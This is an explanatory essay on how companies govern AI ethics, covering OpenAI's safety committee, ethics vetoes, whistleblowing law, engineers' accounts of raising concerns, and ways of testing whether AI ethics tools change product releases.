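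In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the frontier laboratory OpenAI tried to set out formal authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on severe risks and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides and can reject the recommendation, and the board of directors can reverse that decision. In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards, up to halting a release.

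So the staff who know most about the tests can only advise, and people further from the work decide whether to refuse a launch. This division is reasonable if the directors receive the full advice and have time to read it. The framework concentrates on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks, so a hiring product that treated applicants unfairly would probably never reach the group. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

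Outsiders know little about how often the committee halts releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever done so. Metcalf and colleagues similarly noted in 2019 that companies rarely spoke about products they had chosen not to launch. A committee that has never refused a release may be powerless, or product teams may have fixed the problems before it met.

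### Whether ethics teams need a veto

The product manager often decides whether to launch and may lose a bonus by delaying. An ethics team that can only advise therefore has to persuade someone who has a reason to reject its advice. If a company wants fairness results to count even when they are inconvenient, it should give the power to stop a launch to someone who does not gain from launching.

Critics reply that giving the ethics team a veto would make it an opponent of product teams, who would then tell it less and consult it later. A research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if an ethics process is a roadblock with no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

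The research leader's remark describes a process that people can skip, whereas they can't skip a binding gate. Late consultation was also common in Ali and colleagues' study, where most ethics staff had no veto, so fear of a refusal can't have been the main cause there, and launch pressure is a better explanation.

A veto could encourage a manager to start the fairness check earlier. Suppose again that the applicant-ranking system has a one-in-three chance of needing the three-week repair. If nobody can refuse the launch, the manager loses nothing by leaving the check until the end of week four, because she can release the system whatever the check finds. If a reviewer can and will refuse, a late check brings a one-in-three chance of missing the launch date, while starting at once leaves time for the repair. But if she expects an even chance that the reviewer will give in when the launch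 is due, her risk from a late check falls to one in six. It falls to zero if she can avoid the review by calling the launch a pilot.

Critics of a veto argue more convincingly that it discourages candour during consultations. An engineer might show a worrying early result to an adviser but hide it from someone who can stop the project. A reviewer may also block too many launches if the company blames her for harmful products and gives her no credit for good ones. Many interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* did not want the final decision because they thought they lacked the background to weigh fairness against a product's other benefits and drawbacks. None of these studies compares similar teams with and without a veto, so the size of these effects is unknown.

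A company can avoid part of the problem by giving the two jobs to different people. An ethics specialist could help the product team from the first week but have no power over the launch. A separate reviewer could hold the launch if the system breached a limit agreed in advance, and only a named executive could lift the hold, with written reasons. Engineers could then speak fairly freely to the specialist, though they would know the reviewer would see the final results.

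The executive might still lift every hold. *Minimum Viable Ethics* suggests checking this by counting how often the company approves product changes that exceed the limit on a bias measure. If it approves most of them, the reviewer's role is advisory in practice.

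## Raising a concern at work

A reviewer can hold a launch only if she knows about a problem, and at first only one engineer may know. In the hiring example, the gap between groups will change the release only if the engineer notices it, feels safe enough to mention it, has a channel for it (a person or office with a duty to receive the concern), and can either act on it or reach someone who can. Companies often provide some of these conditions without the others. A confidential hotline does not help an engineer who never compared the groups, and a team that discusses the gap openly may still launch on schedule.

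The standard definition of psychological safety comes from Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of work teams at a manufacturing company. She defined it as team members' shared belief that their team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake. An engineer can believe this about her own team and still expect trouble from a vice-president who wants to launch the product.

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. Voice is any attempt to change the organisation, from speaking to a manager to protesting in public. Exit is leaving. Many workers choose neither. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations.

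### What happened to engineers with concerns

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They received 115 survey responses in summer 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The researchers did not limit the study to AI, although most interviewees were building "smart" machines of some kind. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time.

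One interviewee raised concerns on two projects, with different results. When he reported a possible safety fault in simulations of construction cranes, his colleagues investigated at once and found a data-entry error. There had been several well-publicised crane accidents, and everyone wanted the simulations to be right. On the other project, a client wanted insurance software to round off the map coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. He suggested marking borderline properties for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. He left more than one job over ethical concerns, and recalled being so distraught that he threw up in the parking lot before work.

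Another engineer objected to an app that would track employees' locations on their personal phones. He proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed that this was a privacy problem but refused the fix because it was too much work, so nothing changed.

Some people had more success. An engineer working on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A researcher who worried about surveillance moved his project from identifying strangers' faces to checking whether two photographs showed the same person. He argued for the change on the grounds that identification was harder and the team was short of people.

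Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study cannot show how many engineers have none, but a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo gives a rough idea. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would ignore the problem if their job put them in a compromising position. But some who felt regret may have recognised the problem only after the release.

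### A game about what could go wrong

Ethics meetings inside companies are usually confidential, so researchers rarely see who speaks and who holds back. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) tried to get round this by asking 16 people in four existing teams to play a card game. Three teams came from two multinational companies and the fourth was a group of activists. The researchers wanted to know what gives people a "license to critique", meaning permission to raise concerns beyond those listed in a standard or checklist.

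In the game *What Could Go Wrong?*, players draw a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Each player adds a card with a type of user or an event, such as "blind user", "random crashes" or "locusts", and the group discusses what might happen. The teams played for 90 minutes. The researchers then interviewed all but one player separately and asked how the game compared with ethics discussions at work.

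Those discussions were much narrower. Participants described a sense of "scope", an unwritten limit on what the team would consider. A colleague who mentioned the climate impact of large language models found that nobody wanted to hear it. Another participant found it hard to criticise a new technology in a large meeting while the chat filled with praise. One woman had started holding back disagreements after someone told her she was "too negative at work".

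During the game, people talked about the exploitation of workers, surveillance software on company laptops, and effects on society well beyond a product's users. The "random crashes" card led one man to tell his team that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told them before, although they built physical systems and often discussed safety.

The players could speak freely because what they said had no consequences. One said the discussion would not affect his "paycheck next month". Another had seen people in other hypothetical exercises become defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own projects. She also expected resistance if a company made an activity like this compulsory before release. Linking the game to a launch decision would give the results some influence but could make the players more guarded.

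Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics games are unlikely to change products directly, but may help workers find allies. One player said the session had shown her "who my allies are in this fight". Knowing this could matter later to a worker deciding whether to object alone. The researchers did not follow the teams after the sessions, so they don't know whether any of these alliances led to action.

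One company team played with its manager present, and its members said they did not censor themselves. But that team's job was to give ethical guidance, so they were used to criticising products in front of her. Participants on other teams were glad their bosses were absent.

### A pause rule applied to three people

IDEO's pause flag relies on every team member feeling able to stop work. Suppose the company building the applicant-ranking system adopts a similar rule that lets anyone pause a project over an ethical concern. A senior engineer, an employee who joined two months ago, and a contractor on the team all see the gap between groups.

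The senior engineer can use the rule fairly easily because her colleagues are likely to believe her, and she could probably find other work in the company if the dispute went badly. One respondent in Widder and colleagues' survey said that seniority and a wide choice of other projects made it easier to leave a troubling one. But if the senior engineer doesn't pause the project, her colleagues may decide there is no reason to. A woman without an engineering background said in the game study that when an engineer seemed wrong, she thought, "he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong".

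The new employee has the same formal right, but she may not know whether the gap is unusual or whom to ask about it. If she is in the United States on an H-1B visa and loses her job, she would usually have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. One interviewee said that people in this position end up taking "whatever is available". A rule that forbids dismissal for pausing a project would help her only if she trusted the company to follow it.

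A company can get rid of a contractor by not renewing the contract. Several contractors and consultants told Widder and colleagues that they had to compromise their ethics to keep clients happy. Another interviewee's director admitted that the worker's contract ruled out firing him, but warned him that the aid sector was small and his career there was more or less over.

The company would have to settle some details in advance for all three people to be able to use the rule. The concern should go to someone outside the project, because the product manager loses her launch bonus if the pause turns into a delay. The contractor needs to know whether that person will hear him directly or send him back to his agency. A named executive should have to answer in writing within a fixed time, and the disputed work should stop until then. To protect the person who raised the concern, someone outside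 the project could check any poor performance review, reassignment or lost contract that follows a pause. Anonymous reporting might help the new employee, but not much if only three people have seen the results.

A short deadline for the executive's answer would limit the cost of pauses. In the earlier example, a three-week delay cost $300,000, or $20,000 per working day if the cost builds up evenly, so a two-day deadline would cap the cost of each pause at $40,000. Catching the fault saved the company an expected $200,000 after paying for the delay. The rule would therefore pay for itself if at least one pause in five found a fault of that size, even without counting the harm to applicants. If the executive took two weeks to answer, each pause would cost $200,000, and every pause would have to find such a fault for the company to break even.

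### Escalation, collective action, whistleblowing and resignation

If the pause fails, or the company has no such rule, a worker has several other options.

| Route | Who hears the concern | What it is most likely to change | Main risk to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal escalation | Senior managers, lawyers or the ethics team | One feature or release | A reputation as a troublemaker |
| Collective action | Senior leaders, and often the press | A contract or company policy | Dismissal, if the law does not protect the protest |
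| Whistleblowing | A regulator or other authority | Illegal or dangerous conduct | Retaliation and legal costs |
| Resignation | The employer, and the public if the worker speaks out | The worker's own involvement | Loss of income, and sometimes of a visa |

Raising a concern internally is usually the quickest option, and it suits problems the company can fix without giving up the product. It is much less likely to work when the concern is about the business itself. An interviewee at a payday lender told Widder and colleagues that raising his concern would amount to asking the founders to shut down the company.

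Collective action makes it harder for a company to treat a concern as one person's complaint. One interviewee thought that leaders might pause work if they feared losing "a big chunk of employees". In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military project to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. In 2024, Google fired about 50 employees over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices.

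US labour law protects many employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions. It less clearly protects protests about a product's effects on outsiders, and independent contractors and supervisors have no such protection. Organising also requires colleagues to take part, and the one interviewee who described trying to organise a union said, "I was doing that alone".

Whistleblower protection depends heavily on where a person works and what they report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding AI models. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the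 state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 also requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. The new employee would benefit from something like this, but the law would not help anyone on the applicant-ranking team, because their company is not a frontier developer and a biased shortlist is not a catastrophe as the law defines it. California's general whistleblower law might protect the two employees if they reasonably believed that the system broke a state or federal law.

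European Union rules would help the contractor more. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed contractors as well as employees, and organisations must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. But the AI Act's requirements for recruitment systems don't apply until December 2027, so for now he would have to point to a breach of another law, such as the EU's data protection rules.

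Resigning may do little to stop a project if the company can hire a replacement. One respondent to Widder and colleagues' survey turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and thought he might have done more good by taking the job and doing it badly. Leaving had more effect when the person was hard to replace. A client cancelled one project after a contractor left, and another interviewee doubted that his former team could deploy its models without him.

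Two people who resigned from frontier laboratories in 2026 also raised their concerns publicly. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, described a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who remains at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, appears to share much of Coxon's worry. His personal estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

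David Robinson complained about rushed launches at OpenAI when he resigned in October. He also called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it slows down when necessary. It shelved a launch that week, but there is no evidence that Robinson's departure influenced the decision. Robinson made his case in a magazine article, a form of disclosure that SB 53 does not specifically protect.

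Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the people most likely to speak up. He also thought that speaking up works better when the speaker could credibly leave. The hospital engineer's ultimatum fits this, since he changed management's mind by being ready to lose his job. A laboratory that loses its most worried employees may get a burst of public criticism, followed by fewer objections in its own meetings.

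### Whether training is the wrong remedy

*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu and Collins, 2026), a University of Manchester study, draws on interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. It uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from the interviews rather than test a hypothesis. Its central finding is "ethical awareness without ethical agency": the engineers recognised possible harms and often wanted to prevent them, but could not affect the outcome. The study argues that training engineers, a common company response to ethical failures, mostly fails to address this problem.

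The researchers give five reasons:

- Engineers who work far from a product's users feel less responsible for what happens to them.
- Companies hand ethics over to tools and checkboxes.
- Leaders reward speed more than careful work.
- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

One participant thought the concerns were all valid but said, "I think none of them get raised." In the University of Manchester's press release *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), which gives the paper's title as *Who Governs the Builders?*, lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu says that raising concerns "costs you professionally". In her view, "Training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference."

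The abstract reports the pattern across all participants, but neither it nor the release gives the number of people interviewed. The finding would be stronger evidence if it came from 60 people than from six. The study also has no comparison group, such as engineers with similar knowledge at companies that give them authority. People who agree to a long interview about ethics are probably more aware of it than their colleagues. The team plans a larger survey, which could show how common the pattern is.

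The last of the five reasons is also in tension with the claim about training. If engineers lack the training for the judgements they have to make, some training would presumably help. The researchers seem to favour interdisciplinary teams, in which someone better qualified makes those judgements. That is sensible, but engineers still have to know enough to recognise when they need that colleague.

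*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes engineers who seem quite different from the Manchester interviewees. Before the researchers tested their vivid stories, they spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. The organisation's governance team had provided templates, workflows and training modules, but most data scientists thought responsible AI had little to do with their work. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a template and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

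This counts against the idea that engineers generally know and care already. It doesn't prove that the data scientists lacked knowledge, though, because they also put client deadlines first, and people may lose interest in problems they never get time to fix. It also gives little support for training, since training was part of what they ignored. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed provide better evidence of missing knowledge. In those studies, practitioners misread fairness measures or thought they could remove bias by deleting the column for sex. Engineers who believe they have solved a problem this way will not report it, even if they feel safe doing so.

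The value of training therefore depends on which of the four conditions is weakest. In a hypothetical company, an engineer has a 90% chance of noticing a serious fault, a 30% chance of mentioning it if she does, a 50% chance of reaching someone with the authority to act, and a 20% chance that this person acts. Multiplying these gives a 2.7% chance of a fix. Perfect training would raise it only to 3%, while doubling the chance that the decision-maker acts would raise it to 5.4%. If the engineer had only a 10% chance of noticing and the other chances were the same, the chance of a fix would be 0.3%. Training that raised noticing to 50% would increase it fivefold, but only to 1.5%, because most engineers who saw the fault would still say nothing and most managers who heard about it would still launch.

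## Measuring whether a tool changes decisions

Those percentages are hypothetical, and few companies could replace them with real ones. A company usually knows how many teams have adopted an AI ethics tool, and it may have asked them whether the tool was easy to use (its usability). Berman and colleagues distinguish usability from effectiveness, the extent to which using a tool causes the intended result in a given setting. They also distinguish effectiveness from efficacy, which is whether the tool can produce that result under ideal conditions, such as a quiet hour with a researcher.

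A tool that engineers like and use may never change a model, and even one that changes models may not reduce harm. For example, engineers may narrow the gap between groups in a hiring model's results on test data, but job applicants may be no better off if they differ from the people in that data.

### The steps between a tool and a result

Several things have to happen before a tool reduces harm, and a company could measure each of them.

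| Step | Possible measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A team uses the tool | Share of projects with a completed test or assessment | The team may fill in the form after launch |
| The team notices a problem | Faults the team finds, compared with those an independent tester finds | A longer list may contain trivial or unlikely faults |
| Someone proposes a change | Specific repairs in the team's task list | "Monitor fairness" may count as a proposal |
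| A manager approves it | Share of proposals that receive staff and a date | The date may keep moving |
| The product changes | Differences between the tested version and the released one | The team might have made the change anyway |
| People suffer less harm | Wrongful rejections after release, for example | The people affected may have changed too |

Berman and colleagues recommend writing out a tool's theory of change as a series of claims about how the tool will achieve its effect and, ideally, testing every one. Their example is a form for documenting datasets. The form should prevent misuse if a dataset's creators record its important characteristics and other practitioners read the record before deciding whether to use the data. But the creators may not know which characteristics matter, and the readers may use an unsuitable dataset because they have no alternative. A survey about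 whether the form is easy to complete would not detect either problem.

Measuring only the early steps can also make a tool look more successful than it is. Suppose a company starts 100 AI projects in a year. Teams find a problem in 30 and propose a repair for 15 of those, but engineers have time to make only 10 repairs. After the company introduces an AI ethics tool, teams find problems in 60 projects and propose a repair for 30, but engineers still make only 10. A researcher who counted only the problems found would report that the tool had doubled the total, even though the number of repairs had not changed.

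The same tool would have a different effect at a company with more engineers:

| Repairs the engineers have time for | Repairs without the tool | Repairs with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 30 | 15 | 30 |

A definition of effectiveness therefore has to specify the setting. In a trial at the company with time for 30 repairs, the tool would double the number of repairs, but that result could badly mislead a company with time for 10.

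Even with only 10 repairs, the tool could reduce harm by giving the engineers more proposals to choose from. Suppose the number of people each repair would protect is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the engineers always choose the repairs that protect the most. The best 10 of 15 proposals would protect about 66 people each on average, and the best 10 of 30 would protect about 82. The same number of repairs would then protect about a quarter more people. If the engineers chose the easiest repairs instead, the gain might disappear, so an evaluator should record how serious each repaired fault was.

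### What tool designers have evaluated

Between October and December 2022, Berman and colleagues gathered 243 AI ethics tools from earlier reviews and a search of a large computing library. They removed 98, including 35 mathematical methods that practitioners could not use directly and 17 sets of general principles. They chose 27 of the remaining 145 for variety, then read 37 publications about them. The 27 included Fairlearn, model cards and Consequence Scanning, and only partly overlap with the 27 toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied. Berman and colleagues found no sign of use for seven of their 27 tools.

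Most of the evaluations were small and tested whether people could use the tool. Nine publications reported workshops, seven used worked examples, and in three the tool's developers described their own experience of using it. Researchers often recruited participants through their own contacts, and some recruited only from their own company. Several evaluations used the same public datasets, such as 1994 US census records. Participants also tended to work alone, although AI development is usually teamwork and the person using a tool may not make the decisions.

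Usability is still worth testing, because nobody benefits from a tool that people can't understand. In one evaluation of interactive model cards, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what the model did from the tool alone. But usability can conflict with a tool's purpose. Many designers wanted their tools to fit easily into existing work, but also hoped to make practitioners reconsider how they work. Automated fairness software saved time but might leave users with a poorer understanding, according to one evaluation that compared it with an interactive tool.

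Only four of the 37 publications directly discuss effectiveness:

- The designers of Value Cards, a set of teaching materials on fairness, studied its "initial effectiveness" in a classroom.
- The designers of the Model Card Authoring Toolkit, which helps members of a community choose between models, did the same in a series of pilot workshops.
- A publication on Judgment Call, a game about ethical choices in design, attributes its "societal impact" to its effectiveness in helping people explore such questions.
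- A publication on the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, for community groups, warns that measures from user studies "only partially capture" what makes a project succeed.

The Judgment Call publication makes a claim about effectiveness, and the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit publication warns about measuring it. The other two include something like a test, but these took place in a classroom and a community workshop, which cannot show whether a company would change a product.

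The count of four also depends on how strictly one reads the publications. Berman and colleagues leave out a study of Aequitas, another fairness tool, that compared people's willingness to deploy a model before and after a fairness analysis. Willingness to deploy is closer to a release decision than anything measured in a classroom. But each participant played the team's decision-maker and reviewed a colleague's analysis alone, so nobody had to persuade a real manager.

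Berman and colleagues read only public documents in English. They chose public documents because those are all that a potential user or a policymaker can consult. This is a fair reason, but companies may have run better evaluations without publishing them, so the findings describe the published evidence better than they describe what companies know.

More recent research has not filled the gap. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, two were controlled experiments and only three others used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and question them as they go. The review excluded studies of general software engineering, so its count misses a few relevant experiments.

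### The comparison with education

Berman and colleagues look to education for better methods because researchers there have spent decades testing new curricula in busy, varied schools. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which classes will use a new curriculum, then compare their test scores with the other classes' scores. Where that is impossible, they may run a quasi-experiment, such as comparing how much scores changed in two regions when only one adopted a policy. The US Department of Education created the What Works Clearinghouse to judge the quality of such studies so that individual schools would not have to.

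A company could borrow these methods, but developers often update AI ethics tools, so the version in a trial may be out of date before the results appear. Product teams also keep changing how they work. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run trials despite similar problems, such as pupils switching classes and teachers going on strike.

The lack of anything like a test score is harder to overcome. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a team develops AI responsibly, or on what a suitable control group would be. They can compare error rates between groups, but those rates are little help in judging privacy or whether an applicant could challenge a decision. A count of completed model cards would be just as easy to game as a test score, which pupils can raise by getting better at taking tests without learning much else.

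Governments pay for school programmes and have sought evidence about which ones deserve the money. A technology company pays for its own AI ethics tools, faces much less public oversight, and can keep disappointing results private.

### An experiment with vivid stories

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* reports a rare controlled experiment with practitioners. Its researchers had watched data scientists skip their company's templates, so they tested whether vivid stories would make practitioners think harder about possible harms. Each "sticky story" is a short AI-written account of a serious and surprising harm that the reader's own project might cause. In one example, maintenance software learns that a building's accessible lift gets little use, because only one employee needs it, and keeps postponing repairs. The lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours.

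The researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general, because people uninterested in responsible AI would be unlikely to answer an advertisement about it. They received 291 responses and recruited 31 people, but lost the results of two to a software failure. The remaining 29 each examined a project of their own and listed possible harms and remedies under two fairness goals from Microsoft's impact assessment. One goal concerned access to resources and opportunities, and the other outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people.

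Everyone worked on one goal without stories. For the other, the researchers randomly gave each person either two sticky stories or two comparison stories. They also varied which goal came first. The same AI model produced both kinds of story, at about the same length. The comparison stories came from a single plain instruction, while the sticky stories went through eight steps, including looking for people the team might overlook and rewriting each story to make it more surprising. The published averages are consistent with groups of 16 people with sticky stories and 13 with comparison stories.

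| Average per person | Comparison group, no stories | Comparison group, with stories | Sticky-story group, no stories | Sticky-story group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |

People with sticky stories spent about 8 minutes longer on the task than people with comparison stories (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 13 minutes, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). They also listed one more harm each (interval about 0.25 to 1.75). The stories very likely affected both, but with 29 people the size of the effects is uncertain.

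The researchers also report that sticky stories led people to name about 4.5 times as many new categories of harm. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the comparison group happened to name more categories before seeing any stories and so had fewer left to add. Over both tasks, the sticky-story group named about 2.2 categories each, roughly 40% more than the comparison group's 1.5 or so. The imbalance can't explain all of the difference in new categories, which remained when the researchers adjusted for the number people had named at the start.

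Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change between a person's two tasks. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable because both groups had the same practice. But the sticky stories were more concrete, more severe and more surprising, so the comparison doesn't show which of these qualities mattered.

The extra time and the longer lists are also hard to interpret. People may have spent longer because they were thinking carefully, or because the stories puzzled them. They thought aloud to a researcher throughout, which can make people more thorough than usual. The stories described harms in each participant's own project, so some of the additional harms may have come from the AI model. None of the measures assessed whether a harm was likely to happen. One participant found a sticky story "a little far-fetched",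 and in a separate check, evaluators judged 89% of sticky stories relevant, against 98% of the comparison stories.

The experiment covered one step between a tool and a result, noticing a problem, and part of another, proposing a change, since participants also suggested remedies. No colleague had to approve those suggestions, and no release date depended on them. The hypothetical company with time for only 10 repairs might not make any more repairs if it had a longer list of harms.

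Two months later, the researchers sent 25 participants a survey to find out what had happened since. Nine replied, including six who had read sticky stories. The six described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection and checking data labels more strictly, and one said their team had updated its terms and conditions. These replies are encouraging, but nobody inspected the products, and participants who had done something had more reason to answer. The researchers draw no statistical conclusions from the replies.

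### Codes, datasheets and training data

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

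Participants then considered 11 situations based mostly on real dilemmas and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, they could download data to a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between people with and without the code in any situation, among either students or professionals.

This is good evidence that showing people the code does not have a very large effect, but a moderate effect remains possible. Only one of the 63 students chose to download the data, so the code had almost no room to improve their choices. In another situation, about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose one of the actions, compared with 50% of those without it. A real gap of 21 percentage points would matter, but the researchers could not rule out chance after correcting for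 having tested every situation. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more, even before such a correction. The people without the code had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have influenced their choices.

One situation in the study by McNamara and colleagues resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran software to cheat pollution tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write software to evade a test, while some of the others said they would. This fits the idea that stories influence people more than principles do. But the researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with.

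Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets, which describe how people collected a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. Machine-learning engineers thought aloud while working on a facial recognition problem with unfamiliar data, some with a datasheet and some without. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often. Once they had noticed a problem, they also relied heavily on the datasheet to work out its details. According to course slides by Mishra, the study included 23 engineers, and all but one of those who received a datasheet opened it.

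Boyd's engineers received an existing datasheet, but someone has to write a good one first. In the 2022 study *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from a datasheet template. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI, and they often struggled to provide the information that someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need. A company that simply required datasheets might therefore get worse ones than Boyd's participants used.

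Facts about a particular dataset or project may help more than general principles, but the difference in results could also come from what the researchers measured. Boyd and the sticky-stories team mainly measured what people noticed, while McNamara and colleagues asked what people would do. Helping someone notice a fault is probably easier than changing their mind about how to respond. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some engineers a code of ethics and others a datasheet, then recording both what they notice and what they choose.

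In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring a product. About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, their training data, their awareness of AI ethics and their technical knowledge of it. They then examined 8.2 million of the algorithms' predictions for bias.

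Biased training data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. This suggests that an AI ethics tool could do a lot of good in a company by persuading someone to pay for better data. But Cowgill and colleagues studied what engineers built, and a company would also have to decide whether to buy the data and delay the release while its engineers used it.

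### A trial inside a company

Researchers would have to follow teams through real decisions to find out whether a tool changes releases. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives advice on testing the effects of giving people access to AI, and much of it also applies to AI ethics tools. It warns against comparing people who chose to use something with people who did not. Teams that volunteer for a fairness tool probably already care more about fairness than other teams, and might have released better products than those teams even without the tool.

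According to the guidelines, random assignment is the only credible way to estimate such effects. Berman and colleagues also accept quasi-experiments where random assignment is impractical. The disagreement hardly matters for many companies, because they can't train every team at once and could easily draw lots to decide which teams go first.

Suppose a company has 40 product teams that each release a new version of a model every quarter. No team has the tool in the first quarter. The company then gives it to 10 more randomly chosen teams each quarter, until all 40 have it in the fifth. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. In the second, third and fourth quarters, researchers can compare teams with and without the tool in the same quarter, so that a new law or a hiring freeze affects both groups.

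The researchers also have to decide what the waiting teams do. If those teams carry on as before while the others receive the tool, a day's training and regular visits from a specialist, the trial tests the combined effect of all three. That may be what the company wants to know, but to test the tool alone, it could give the waiting teams the same training and visits.

#### Choosing the outcomes

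An independent tester should measure the main outcome by examining every team's release in the same way, without knowing which teams have the tool. The tool's own forms can't provide this measure because only the teams that have the tool fill them in. For products like the applicant-ranking system, the tester could measure how often each version wrongly rejects qualified people from each group. Researchers could use the company's ordinary records to trace the steps leading up to each release, including which repairs teams proposed, which ones managers approved and whether the launch date changed. Later, they could check whether qualified applicants from each group were getting interviews at similar rates.

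The tester will sometimes find a serious fault in a release from a team that is still waiting for the tool. Saying nothing would harm applicants, but telling the team would change the result. The tester could record the measurement when a team submits its final version, then report any serious fault before launch. The trial would then measure what teams submit on their own, and applicants would still benefit from the test.

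A trial like this needs many releases. Suppose 10% of releases include a fairness repair without the tool, and the company hopes to raise that to 20%. A standard calculation shows that the company would need about 200 releases with the tool and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forty teams produce only 200 releases over five quarters, 100 with the tool and 100 without it. The trial would actually need more than 400, because releases from one team tend to resemble each other. The company could run the trial for longer or join with other firms. It could also measure the size of the gap between groups in each release, which gives more information than recording only whether a team made a repair.

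#### Contamination between teams

Engineers talk to each other and change teams, so some of the waiting teams will probably get the tool early. This makes the two groups more alike and could hide a real effect.

Sharing repair engineers between teams can cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, suppose half of the 100 projects have the tool and the company still has time for only 10 repairs. The projects with the tool produce two-thirds of the proposals, so they would probably get about seven of the repairs, leaving three for the others. The trial would appear to show that the tool roughly doubles repairs, although the company's total is still 10.

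The company could reduce both problems by randomly assigning the tool to whole divisions that have their own engineers. But a firm with 40 teams might have only six divisions, and chance differences between so few could easily hide the tool's effect. Researchers who have to randomise by team should at least report the company's total number of repairs alongside the comparison.

#### Why a company might refuse

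Testing every release costs money, and product teams may see it as one more delay. Lawyers may object more strongly, because the trial would create a dated record of faults in products the company later released. A company that has told customers and regulators about its AI ethics tool also risks producing evidence, which others might see, that the tool changes nothing. Where the law requires an assessment, the company can't withhold it from some teams, though it could still compare two versions.

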